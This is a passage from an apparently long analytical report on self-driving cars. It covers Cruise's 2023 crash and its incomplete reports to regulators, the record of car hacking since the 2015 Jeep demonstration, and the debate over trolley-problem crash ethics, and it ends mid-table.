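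NHTSA's rules call for crash reports to describe events before, during and after the crash. A paralegal drafted Cruise's first report, and a senior lawyer and the communications director approved it with no mention that the car had dragged the woman. In the second report, a week later, Cruise said it had nothing to add. The paralegal had asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman. One employee replied "unfortunately no", referring to her medical condition, and the paralegal took this as an answer to both questions. Cruise described the dragging only in its third report, in early November, after General Motors had pressed for it. By then Forbes had published a city politician's account of the dragging and the DMV had suspended Cruise.

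### Why the review blamed the leadership

Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's "poor leadership", bad judgment, weak coordination and "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Nobody was responsible for telling officials what had happened. Different employees attended different meetings, and some saw the full video for the first time alongside the officials they were briefing. The chief legal officer said he had met the DMV without knowing about the dragging. Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day.

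Competition may have contributed, though the evidence is indirect. Cruise was trying to expand quickly, and the head of the DMV was due at its offices the day after the crash to discuss a larger San Francisco fleet. When safety staff asked that day whether to take the cars off the road until engineers had a fix, the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it. But the internal messages that Quinn Emanuel quotes are mostly about headlines and critics, not about falling behind Waymo.

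The firm did not find that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. Its best argument was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and shown it to the city the same day, so hiding it from the DMV would have made little sense. This is reasonable as an account of the briefings, but the firm was not a neutral judge. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The firm also did not interview any regulators.

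Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge that did include intent. The offence was giving NHTSA a false record in order to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. The admission is hard to reconcile with an innocent explanation of the written reports, though companies settle cases for many reasons.

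### Suspension, penalties and closure

On 24 October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, citing two main grounds. The cars were "not safe for the public's operation", in a finding quoted by InsideEVs, and the DMV wrote that Cruise's failure to disclose the pullover had hindered its ability to judge whether they were safe. The DMV had learned of the pullover from another government agency. The suspension had no fixed length, and the Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers, according to KQED.

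Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. It said the update would have kept the car still on 2 October. Vogt resigned, other leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its staff.

Cruise paid modest fines of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*) and $1.5 million to NHTSA, according to the radio station KSFO. It paid $500,000 to settle the criminal charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off a trial as long as the company keeps to its terms. The prosecutor Martha Boersch said when announcing the agreement that self-driving companies "must be fully truthful in their reports to their regulators" (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million (Koopman, 2024, *Lessons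 from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*).

In December 2024 General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and use the technology for driver assistance in its own cars. It blamed an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to build up the business. It did not blame the crash, but the crash had made both problems worse, because Cruise spent most of 2024 rebuilding while Waymo carried passengers in Cruise's home city.

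### The case for Cruise

A human driver started this crash, and the police found that driver most at fault. They also cited the injured woman for a traffic violation. The driver fled and had still not been caught when Koopman wrote in 2024, so Cruise, whose car stayed at the scene, faced far greater consequences. On the morning of the suspension, Vogt pleaded with the head of the DMV and asked whether it was right to suspend a permit over a "human led accident".

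Cruise also said this was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. With only one injury, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one per 200 million miles to more than one per million, which is too wide to tell whether Cruise's cars were safer or more dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers.

The software engineer Luu, who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report, thought the conduct it condemned was normal at technology companies, and probably more open than at most. That may well be true, and it helps explain how so many people at Cruise could know about the dragging without anyone insisting on telling the DMV. But it isn't much of a defence for a company that runs cars on public streets, because regulators depended on Cruise for the sensor data and most of the video.

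The Nissan driver's actions don't explain the last 20 feet either. After the robotaxi had stopped, its own software started it moving again, which injured the woman further or at least risked doing so.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of what General Motors had invested in Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, but the DMV had left it a way to resume operations, and General Motors decided not to take it. If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, the DMV might still have suspended it on safety grounds, though probably for less time. Koopman thought the handling of the crash, more than the crash itself, shut down Cruise's operations.

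### Who had predicted it

None of the six dangers that forecasters named around 2015 concerned what a driverless car should do after hitting someone. The question may have seemed remote because every test car then had a safety operator who could get out and look, but developers have to settle it before they put a car on the road without one.

Sivak and Schoettle came closest to predicting this failure when they doubted that programmers could give a computer everything an experienced driver knows. A driver who sees a person disappear in front of the car and then feels a bump knows not to drive on. Their doubt fits the general type of failure, but nobody could have used it to find the fault in Cruise's rules. Urmson's assurance that the cars would learn to handle unexpected situations held up less well. Cruise's engineers had written a rule for what the car should do after a collision, and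 the car applied it to the wrong kind of collision.

Cummings gave more specific warnings later, in the IEEE Spectrum article she published before the crash. It described how a Cruise car had run into the back of a bus in March 2023. The car's laser sensors had located the bus correctly, but its software overrode their data with a wrong estimate of where the bus ended. Cummings concluded that such failures are "extremely hard to predict". In October a Cruise car again acted on a wrong estimate despite good evidence, this time from the camera that showed the woman's legs. The crash supported her conclusion, but almost any strange accident would have done so.

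Cruise staff internally called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through a collision like this one an "insane hypothetical". Koopman disagreed, because cars sometimes throw people into the next lane. Asking what the car would do if it lost sight of someone it had just hit didn't require predicting this particular sequence. Safety engineers in other industries routinely ask that kind of question.

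The warnings about companies held up better. Cummings wrote that, without proper regulation, firms would cut corners to reach the market quickly, that they "should not be left to police themselves", and that regulators should be wary of their habit of blaming humans. Within hours of the October crash, Cruise's leaders were focusing almost entirely on the Nissan's driver. San Francisco had also asked the Public Utilities Commission to set safety requirements before letting the fleets expand (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). The commission approved the expansion anyway in August 2023. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet.

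Neither Cummings nor the city predicted that a company would withhold the worst fact about a crash from its regulator, but forecasters in 2015 had good reason to expect it. That September, General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges over a deadly ignition-switch defect that it had concealed from NHTSA. Volkswagen admitted the same month that it had rigged its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. Yet people writing about self-driving cars that year worried a great deal about hackers and very little about whether manufacturers would tell the truth after a crash.

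## Hacking: a demonstrated danger that criminals rarely pursued

The worry about hackers had a sound basis. In July 2015, two security researchers took remote control of a Jeep on an American highway while a journalist was driving it, and researchers have broken into many other cars since. But as of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal, terrorist or government causing a crash by taking over a car remotely. Attackers have mostly stolen cars, copied data and demanded money.

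### What people predicted

The best-known warning comes from a 2014 report by the FBI's Strategic Issues Group, which the Guardian obtained through a public records request. The agents wrote that autonomy would create "ways for a car to be more of a potential lethal weapon", according to the Guardian's story, reprinted in The Irish Times as *FBI warns driverless cars could be ‘lethal weapons’*. Their main example was a criminal whose hands and eyes were free because the car steered itself. They expected Congress to approve the cars within five to seven years. They also thought the cars would reduce collisions, make suspects easier to follow, and be poor at evasive driving.

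None of the passages that the Guardian quoted mentions a bomb or a hacker. Its reporter wrote that the phrase "lethal weapon" "presumably" reflected fears of criminals overriding safety features, or of terrorists programming cars packed with explosives. Other outlets dropped the "presumably". PropertyCasualty360 (2014), an insurance trade publication, listed the car bomb among the report's own scenarios. The Week's *FBI warns Google's driverless cars could be used for terrorism* summed up the report as "There could soon be self-driving car bombs." Government Technology's *FBI Says Autonomous Vehicles Could Be Lethal Weapons* (2014) presented the FBI's warning as one about hacking and gave the hypothetical example of someone hacking a car to attack pedestrians.

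Protecting a self-driving car from hackers would not stop someone from using it to deliver a bomb. A hacker takes control remotely from the people in the car, but the bomber would be the car's own user, and the software would drive to the address it was given, as its makers intended. To prevent this, a robotaxi company would have to check who its customers are, watch the cabin on camera, or refuse some destinations.

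Senator Edward Markey's February 2015 report, *Tracking & Hacking*, dealt only with attacks by outsiders. Markey had questioned the major carmakers, and 16 replied. Nearly all new cars had wireless connections that might let an attacker in, but only two companies could describe a way to detect and respond to an intrusion as it happened. Markey identified these weaknesses but did not say how many attacks to expect. That July, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Security and Privacy in Your Car Act, which Congress never passed. It would have had federal agencies set security standards and, according to Blumenthal's office, created a "cyber dashboard" to show buyers how well each car protected them.

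### The Jeep on Interstate 64

Charlie Miller, then a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek, of the security firm IOActive, had already made a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape brake or swerve in 2013 by plugging in a laptop. Carmakers replied that a criminal would need to be inside the car. "We figured we'd have to show them you can do it remotely," Miller said in Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*.

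Miller explained why this had become possible in The Christian Science Monitor's *A hacker's guide to fixing automotive cybersecurity* (2017). Since the late 1980s, carmakers have connected a car's components through a shared network to save on wiring. Every component receives every message, with no way to identify the sender. That was harmless while the network had no link to the outside world and no computer could steer. Then carmakers added parking assistance and automatic braking, which let computers send commands to the steering and brakes. They also connected the entertainment unit to the internet for traffic reports and restaurant tips.

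In the Jeep, the researchers found a flaw that let them run commands on the entertainment unit over the mobile phone network. A separate chip was supposed to keep that unit from sending messages to the driving controls. But the chip accepted new software without checking its source, so the researchers could reprogram it to pass their messages on. The car then responded to these messages as if they came from one of its own components.

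The driver was Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, who had agreed to take part. The wipers and radio came on by themselves. Then the researchers disabled the transmission, and the Jeep slowed on Interstate 64 near St. Louis with a lorry coming up behind it. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin, 2015) reports that Greenberg was badly frightened. The researchers later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

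Fears of a mass attack rest largely on Miller's later account, *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (Miller, 2019). He recalled that he could have reached any one of 1.4 million vehicles across the United States from his living room if it was switched on.

Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, had known of a possible flaw since January 2014, according to its filings, and the researchers had contacted it that October. Days before the Wired story, the company offered owners a software update but did not tell them that hackers could control parts of the car. Days after the story, it recalled 1.4 million vehicles. It could not update them over the air, so it mailed USB sticks to owners or asked them to visit a dealer. The phone company Sprint also blocked the researchers' route on its network, which protected cars whose owners never installed the update (eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked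 a Jeep Remotely* (2015)).

### The record to December 2026

Miller predicted in 2017 that cars would become more vulnerable as carmakers added features and connections. The prediction was right, at least judging by how often researchers have hacked them. A Chinese team, Keen Security Lab, remotely operated a Tesla's brakes in 2016. A year later Jason Hughes broke into the server Tesla used to communicate with its whole fleet, and reportedly made a car move from hundreds of miles away. In 2022 researchers found ways into many manufacturers' cars through their websites and cloud services. In 2023 another team used a Tesla's Bluetooth connection to reach its internal control networks. Paganini (2026), in *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars*, described a remote attack on a pickup's lights, audio and cabin surveillance.

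All of these people were researchers, and most told the manufacturer what they had found. The public evidence on malicious takeovers is consistent, though none of it is conclusive:

- Tamás Pentz of PCA Cyber Security, a Hungarian firm that tests cars for carmakers, said that no such attacks were on record and that most of the vulnerabilities appeared only in research (McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*).
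- A group of European Union cybersecurity authorities reviewed the evidence in NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026). For takeovers of vehicle controls it cited only researchers' demonstrations, and it knew of no attack on the AI systems inside cars.
- Waymo says that no outsider has ever seized control of its cars. A Tesla vice president told a Senate committee the same about Tesla's, but as Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Told Congress No One Has Ever Taken Control of Its Cars* points out, Keen and Hughes had done just that. The answer is defensible only if it refers to criminals.

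Security firms have a reason to report attacks because they sell protection. When a firm that sells security tests says it knows of none, that is better evidence than the word of a carmaker, which has a reason to deny them.

No one has publicly reported a driverless car bomb either. The FBI's timing was good, since Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, within the predicted five to seven years, though under Arizona's rules rather than an act of Congress. But the prediction has hardly been tested. Most driverless cars belong to taxi companies, which can track and stop them, and terrorists who wanted to use a vehicle as a weapon have driven it themselves. A man in a lorry killed 86 people in Nice in 2016, and another in a pickup killed 14 in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. Driverless cars would add little for attackers who do not expect to survive, but they could be more useful to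 those who want to escape or to attack several places at once.

### What attackers did instead

Car thieves adopted hacking early. In August 2016, Fortune reported that hackers in Houston were suspected of stealing more than 100 SUVs and trucks. According to the security company Kaspersky, some thieves now use a device that connects to a car's internal network and imitates the signals of the real key. One victim was Ian Tabor, a car security researcher, whose car was accessed through the wiring behind a headlight. These attacks exploit the same weakness as the Jeep demonstration, a network that accepts messages without verifying their source, but the thief has to stand next to the car and wants to drive it away undamaged.

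Extortion is newer and comes closer to the predictions. Smashing Security's *How hackers turned Russian cars into pumpkins* (2026), a podcast episode, describes hackers who disabled Chinese-made cars in Russia, then phoned the owners and asked for about $550 to restore them. Earlier that year, an attack on Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, left some owners unable to unlock or start their cars with its app. Pentz's statement that no attacks are on record is therefore true only of takeovers of the driving controls. Disabling a car at the wrong moment could also cause a crash, even if the attacker only wants money.

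Other attackers targeted the industry's computer systems instead of its cars. Toyota lost 240 gigabytes of data in 2024, including customer information. In June of that year, ransomware disabled the software that about 15,000 North American car dealerships used to run their businesses. A cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's production for about five weeks in 2025, and Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to the British economy at £1.9 billion. None of these attacks affected how cars on the road behaved, but the attacks probably cost far more than all known attacks on individual cars.

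Hackers can also reach cars through a company's servers. In 2024 researchers found they could locate, unlock and start millions of Kias using only the licence plate. A similar flaw, since repaired, affected every connected car from two manufacturers, according to Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock*. A University of Gothenburg study found that more than a third of the software flaws in connected cars were in outside apps, websites and cloud services (McRae, 2026, *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*). Pentz worries most about spying, because a compromised car can reveal where its owner goes, how many people are on board and what they say.

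People who wanted to interfere with robotaxis found much easier methods than hacking. In 2023 activists in San Francisco discovered that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise one. A crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a Waymo in February 2024, and protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. Also in 2025, a prankster jammed a San Francisco street by getting 50 people to order Waymos at the same time. Some called it the first "DDoS" of Waymo, after attacks that overwhelm a website with requests, but everyone involved had used the app normally.

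Mary Cummings told the Senate in 2016 that people might commandeer driverless cars out of malice or for fun. She was right about the motives, but nobody had to take control of a car to interfere with it. Anyone could stop one with a traffic cone, because the cars were programmed to stop in uncertain situations.

### Why there were so few takeovers

The simplest explanation is that crashing a stranger's car doesn't pay. An expert quoted by the magazine Auto Express said that most criminals want money and have little interest in causing harm, and that terrorists and hostile governments might find disruption more appealing. This fits the record well, since criminals attacked cars when they could sell the car, sell the data or demand a ransom. But the lack of profit does little to explain why no terrorist, government or murderer has tried to crash a car by hacking it.

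The effort of hacking a car probably deters would-be murderers, who have many easier ways to kill one person. Miller and Valasek were among the best in their field, and they took a year to hack the Jeep. Their method would not have worked on a Toyota.

A mass attack takes far less effort per car, because most of the work goes into hacking the first one. If both researchers had worked full-time, they would have spent about 4,000 hours, or about ten seconds for each of 1.4 million vehicles. The effort required therefore explains the absence of small attacks better than the absence of large ones. Large attacks probably didn't happen because few people had both the skill and the desire to carry one out. In 2019 Miller was disappointed that only Keen had produced comparable work.

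Better defences also helped. According to Miller, if the Jeep's chip had verified its new software, he and Valasek would probably have given up before they reached the brakes. Tesla added such a check after Keen's attack. Many newer cars also have a central gateway that filters messages between the entertainment unit and the driving controls. Pentz notes that carmakers can't separate the two completely, because features such as parking assistance need both the screen and the steering.

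Regulators later made some of this compulsory. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life, covering design, suppliers, monitoring and response to attacks. Regulation 156 does the same for software updates. ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, sets out methods for finding and reducing the risks. The European Union applied Regulation 155 to new vehicle types in July 2022 and to all new vehicles two years later, and carmakers can't sell new vehicles there unless they comply. Kaspersky reports that carmakers stopped selling several older models in 2024, including the petrol Porsche Macan and the Volkswagen Up!, because their designs predated the rules.

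The rules came too late to explain the first six or seven quiet years. They don't apply in the United States, although American drivers benefit when a carmaker builds the same electronics for every market. They also don't protect cars already on the road. Kaspersky considers cars of the Jeep's generation the most vulnerable, since they have digital controls and internet connections but few defences, and nobody plans serious security updates for them. There is no sign that criminals have crashed any of these older cars, which suggests that defences are not the main reason for the quiet.

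The small number of driverless cars explains even less. A remote attacker doesn't need a driverless car, as the Jeep hack showed, and millions of connected cars have been on the road for a decade. The small number matters mainly for the car-bomb scenario, which requires a car that can drive itself.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. Miller wrote that the Jeep attack left "almost no forensic evidence". He and Valasek attacked the car hundreds of times, and it never alerted Chrysler. The NIS Cooperation Group likewise thought that an attack on a car's AI would be hard to prove. Police investigating a fatal crash will usually suspect speed, alcohol or phone use.

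Even so, only a limited number of attacks could have gone unnoticed. Suppose investigators would recognise only one malicious crash in a hundred. By the rule of three, a decade without a confirmed case is still compatible with up to about 300 such crashes, or 30 a year. Thirty possible murders a year would be horrifying, but roughly 40,000 people a year die on American roads. Occasional assassinations could therefore have stayed hidden, but a common crime could not. Nor could extortion, because the attacker has to tell the victim.

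These explanations overlap, and the public record can't settle how much each one contributed. Better evidence could:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What the record shows so far |
|---|---|---|
| Little profit | Attacks increase when criminals find a way to get paid | Theft and ransom, but no crashes for their own sake |
| Too much effort | Attacks increase when tools become cheaper, and concentrate on software that many models share | Researchers needed a year for the Jeep, but some website flaws exposed many brands |
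| Better defences | Protected cars suffer fewer attacks than older cars of the same brand | Few attacks on the driving controls of either |
| Few driverless cars | Attacks increase with the size of the fleet | Almost none on large fleets of ordinary connected cars |
| Under-reporting | Examining a random sample of unexplained crashes reveals intrusions | Nobody has published such a study |

The last of these studies would be the most useful, but it would require cars that keep secure records of intrusions. In 2017, Miller was asking for cars that could at least detect them. For now, low profit and high effort seem to be the main reasons attacks were rare, because they also explain which attacks did occur.

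### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning about hacking can prevent the crashes it predicts. If researchers predict that criminals will crash a certain car by hacking it, and the manufacturer fixes the flaw, the crashes don't happen. Anyone who judges the prediction only by outcomes will count it as a false alarm, even though it may have saved lives.

The Jeep is a very clear example. Before July 2015, a capable attacker could reach 1.4 million vehicles. Within weeks, Sprint had blocked that access and owners were installing the fix. The publicity mattered, since Fiat Chrysler had known about the problem for at least nine months and recalled the cars only after the Wired story. Miller and Valasek removed a danger, but nobody can say whether a criminal would have found and used the flaw if they had kept quiet.

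Anyone whose warning didn't come true can say that the warning prevented the harm, so the claim needs a test. If a warning prevented an attack, someone must have changed something because of it, the change must have come in time, and people who went without the change should have fared worse. The Jeep recall meets the first two conditions. The broader claim that warnings in 2015 saved the whole industry from a wave of attacks does poorly on the third, because owners of poorly protected older cars have not suffered such a wave.

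The warnings also led the people with the rare skills to work on protecting cars. By 2019 Miller was designing security for Cruise's driverless cars. In a talk that Cadence summarised, he described cars that accepted no incoming connections and kept their encryption keys in protected hardware. He said a driverless car could also do without the diagnostic port that the law requires in ordinary cars, and that its bonnet could be locked. Valasek also worked at Cruise. The company failed for reasons unrelated to hackers, and both men moved to its owner, General Motors.

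Miller and Valasek (2025) reviewed the decade in an August 2025 conference keynote, *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*. In the abstract, they promised to describe what had changed and the "trials and tribulations" of automotive security, and to make a prediction for the future given new threats. Like most people who work in car security, they evidently did not think the problem was solved.

### A whole fleet at once

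A strong objection to taking comfort from this record is that it is short. Ordinary crashes happen one at a time, so billions of miles of driving provide a lot of evidence about their rate. But an attacker who controlled a manufacturer's update system could hit every car it had made at once. Exposure to that kind of attack is better measured in years than in miles, and only about eleven years have passed since the Jeep hack.

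Eleven years without a fleet attack show that such attacks are not a regular event, but rule out little else. If the chance of one were 5% a year, a number invented for illustration, there would still be a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of seeing none in eleven years. Even at 20% a year, that chance would be about 9%. If an attack would kill 2,000 people, a 5% annual chance amounts to an average of 100 deaths a year, even though most decades would pass without an attack.

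Many cars can fail at once, as happened when an accidental outage stopped robotaxis across Wuhan. Manufacturers can also disable vehicles deliberately. In 2022 a tractor maker remotely shut down machines that Russian forces had stolen in Ukraine. In 2025 Ruter, a Norwegian transport operator, tested its Chinese-built buses and found that the manufacturer could remotely stop them or put them out of service. Neither case involved hacking, and a government that could compel a manufacturer could use the same kind of access to disable its vehicles.

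Experts from the NIS Cooperation Group assessed 107 risks and put 14 in the top group. One of the 14 was that a hostile state could force a carmaker or supplier to send out a malicious update, which the experts called a "black swan", not highly likely but devastating. Regulation 155 offers little protection against it, because manufacturers check the contents of their own updates. The group recommended restricting high-risk suppliers. The United States had already adopted a rule in January 2025 that bars certain Chinese and Russian software from connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year.

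It is less clear what an attacker would do with a fleet. Carscoops' *The Car-Hacking Threat Is Real, Just Not The One Hollywood Sold You* (2026) argues that shutting vehicles down is much more realistic than steering them into things, because the driving controls sit behind several layers of security and a hacker would be a poor remote driver. Police cars that won't start would be damaging enough. The objection about remote driving is weaker for driverless cars, whose software can already detect the road and steer. An attacker would only have to change where the car goes or what it avoids. The forecasters of 2014 were right on this point that autonomy adds to the danger, though ten years of data can't show by how much.

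Still, anyone who predicts a fleet attack needs a better defense than that it hasn't happened yet, since that would apply no matter how many years passed without one. They should also expect smaller or failed attacks first, such as ransom demands against whole fleets, malicious updates that a carmaker catches, or intruders in the servers that control the cars. The Russian cases are a modest sign of this. Several years without more such incidents would be a reason to lower the estimate.

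### AI and the cost of an attack

In 2026, AI tools led to a surge in the discovery of software flaws. A modern car has more than 100 million lines of code from many suppliers, and Gianfranco Vinucci of PCA told McManus that checking every line is practically impossible. AI makes such checking more feasible for both carmakers and attackers. Tom's Guide's *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* also raises the possibility of self-spreading attacks that make vehicles behave dangerously.

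How much AI raises the risk of an attack depends on what had been holding attackers back. If it was mainly the year of expert work required, AI weakens the best protection that drivers have had. If it was the lack of profit, easier attacks will mostly mean more theft and extortion, which are already profitable. AI changes the risk from governments less. The most capable of them could already afford a team like Miller and Valasek, so something else must have restrained them, such as fear of retaliation.

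Defenders gain from AI too, and they can now repair many cars overnight through software updates, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to mail USB sticks. But attackers could use the same update systems to reach every car at once, which is why experts quoted in Pal (2026), *Your next car’s software update could become its biggest security risk*, regard them as a national security concern. The benefits of these systems probably still outweigh the risks, since a flaw that nobody can fix stays dangerous for as long as the car is on the road. AI can find flaws in many cars from the 2010s as easily as in other cars, but their owners may never receive a fix. The odds of a serious attack have therefore probably risen, most of all for older connected cars and for attacks that disable vehicles, but there is too little data to estimate by how much.

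In a 2026 survey reported by McManus, 83% of automotive software developers thought that cars were likely to be significant targets for hackers within three years. Unlike most of the forecasts from 2015, this one has a deadline. But the 83% is the share of developers who agreed, not the probability of an attack, and "significant targets" is vague. The developers may already be right if the phrase covers drivers having to pay $550 to get their cars back. If it means hackers causing crashes, no criminal has done this as far as anyone knows, though they have had the opportunity since 2015.

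## Programmed life-and-death choices: the dilemma that dominated the ethics debate

Philosophers worried about what makers would program a car to do, rather than about outsiders hacking it. If a crash was unavoidable but the car could still steer, someone would have to decide in advance whom it should hit, and people who disliked the decision might refuse to buy the car. This choice resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment from the 1960s in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

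### The case for crash rules

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, did much to bring the problem to the industry's attention. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin (2016) imagined a car that can swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, and will kill both if it does not swerve. He argued that braking would not always be the answer, because hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with a lorry close behind, and some crashes will happen whatever the car does. He concluded that cars would need "crash-optimization", a way to choose the least harmful crash.

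Choosing the least harmful crash can be unfair, though. If a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will probably do less harm by hitting the one with a helmet, but that choice penalises people for wearing helmets. In another of Lin's cases, a car on a cliff road meets a school bus. If each of the 30 people involved has a one in three chance of dying in the collision, the expected toll is 10, so a car that minimised deaths would drive its passenger off the cliff, though the passenger may never have agreed to that. Lin added that people forgive a driver who reacts badly in a split second, but might see the same choice as premeditated homicide if a programmer made it a year earlier.

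Lin raised these as questions and warned of a possible public backlash if companies ignored them. MIT Technology Review went further in the introduction to *Why Self-Driving Cars Must Be Programmed to Kill* (2015), stating that carmakers "must solve an impossible ethical dilemma" before self-driving cars could become widespread.

### What people said they wanted

The magazine was covering an early version of a paper that appeared in *Science* in June 2016, a week before Tesla disclosed Joshua Brown's death. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, reported six online surveys of Americans, each with between 182 and 451 participants. These were the main results:

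| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian? | 23% approved |
| How likely are you to buy a car that protects its passengers, or one that minimises casualties, if a family member is riding with you? | Medians of 50 and 19 out of 100 |
| How likely are you to buy a car if the government does not regulate these choices, or if it requires cars to minimise casualties? | Medians of 59 and 21 out of 100 |

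People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to buy such cars, but wanted their own car to protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring such sacrifices could cause more deaths than it prevented, because it might delay the adoption of safer cars.

Bonnefon and colleagues cautioned that their participants, whom they paid 25 cents each, were not necessarily representative of Americans and were giving first reactions to a product nobody could buy. The gap in willingness to buy was very large, but the researchers wrote that it might not last.

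Rahwan's group at MIT then put the question to a much larger public through an online game called the Moral Machine. Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed and the player chose which of two groups it would kill. The groups could include pregnant women, doctors, athletes and dogs (*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, 2017). By the time the team published its results in *Nature* in 2018, it had collected nearly 40 million decisions (*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, 2022) from 233 countries and territories (*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*). Players most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied between cultures.

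We learn little about driving from even 40 million answers if the question is unrealistic. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) ran a similar survey with time pressure and a third option, and got different results.

### The crash record

No official investigation appears to have found a crash in which a car compared possible victims and chose which one to hit. Brown's Tesla never reacted to the truck, and Uber's software in Tempe did not predict in time that Elaine Herzberg would walk into the car's path. The Cruise robotaxi's software commanded a swerve, but the woman the car hit was the only person in its way.

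*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed crash reports to NHTSA and California's test records, and found that the main technical failures were errors of perception and classification. A car must recognise the people involved before it can make a programmed choice between their lives.

A case may have happened without becoming known, since few crashes get an investigation as detailed as the one in Tempe. A car could have swerved away from one person and into another without anyone outside the company learning how its software had compared the two paths. But such a death would probably have attracted a lot of attention, because so many journalists and philosophers had been expecting one.

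### Why such crashes are hard to find

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, argued that the dilemma requires both an unavoidable crash and a car that can still control whom it hits, and that these rarely occur together. At low speed, the car may have time to choose, but hitting a wall will probably only injure the passenger, so the choice is no longer one life against another. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car probably can't do much to change what it hits. Mechanical failure doesn't easily produce the dilemma either, because a car whose brakes have failed may well have lost other systems too, whereas the cars in the Moral Machine had no brakes but could still steer perfectly.

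Braking is also usually better than swerving. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) argued from the physics of tyres and the limits of the car's information that braking in a straight line is always less risky. Tyres have limited grip, and a car that uses it to turn has less left for slowing down. For example, a car doing 40 mph that brakes at 7 metres per second squared will have slowed to about 23 mph after 15 metres. If it spends most of its grip on a swerve, it may hit somebody else at close to its original speed. "Always" may be too strong, because a car with a clear lane beside it may do better to steer around an obstacle, but a car with that option doesn't face a dilemma.

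The car also has to act on estimates. Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, described a truck veering towards a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. It would have to estimate how heavy the truck's load is, whether the truck driver is about to brake, whether all five passengers are wearing seat belts, and whether the man will jump clear. Many people who would refuse to save the passengers if it meant certain death for the man might accept a 1% chance of killing him. The trolley problem doesn't help with that judgment, because it assumes that every outcome is certain.

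Nyholm and Smids saw two other differences. The person at the trolley switch decides alone and on the spot, while engineers, lawyers, officials and the public can take years to decide how to program a car and can consider anything they think relevant. Philosophers also usually set aside legal and moral responsibility when they discuss the trolley problem, but nobody can set it aside after a real crash.

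These objections don't make the thought experiment useless. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) compared it to the ideal gas law, which helps explain real gases although no ideal gas exists. Before a car can minimise expected harm, someone has to say what counts as harm and whether anything else matters, and simple cases can help with that. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and a self-driving car could save the crowd by ramming the motorcyclist. Few people would say the car must do so. If it need not, minimising harm cannot be the only rule. This is a good defence of the trolley problem as a philosophical tool, but it doesn't support the prediction that cars would face such choices on the road.

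### How ordinary driving shares out risk

The critics' best point is that programmers do make life-and-death choices, but mostly about ordinary driving. When a car passes a cyclist, its position in the lane makes a crash slightly more likely for some people and less likely for others. Human drivers choose that position by feel, each a little differently, while a company's software applies the same policy in every car, so a small difference in the policy can add up to a number of deaths.

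Suppose a robotaxi overtakes a cyclist while cars approach in the other lane, and has three metres of free space to divide between them. With invented numbers, say that a collision kills the cyclist one time in five, and that a collision with an oncoming car kills one person in either car one time in twenty. These are the results for every 100 million overtakes:

| Gap to cyclist | Gap to oncoming cars | Cyclists hit | Cars hit | Cyclists killed | Car occupants killed | Total deaths |
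|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2 m | 10 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.05 |
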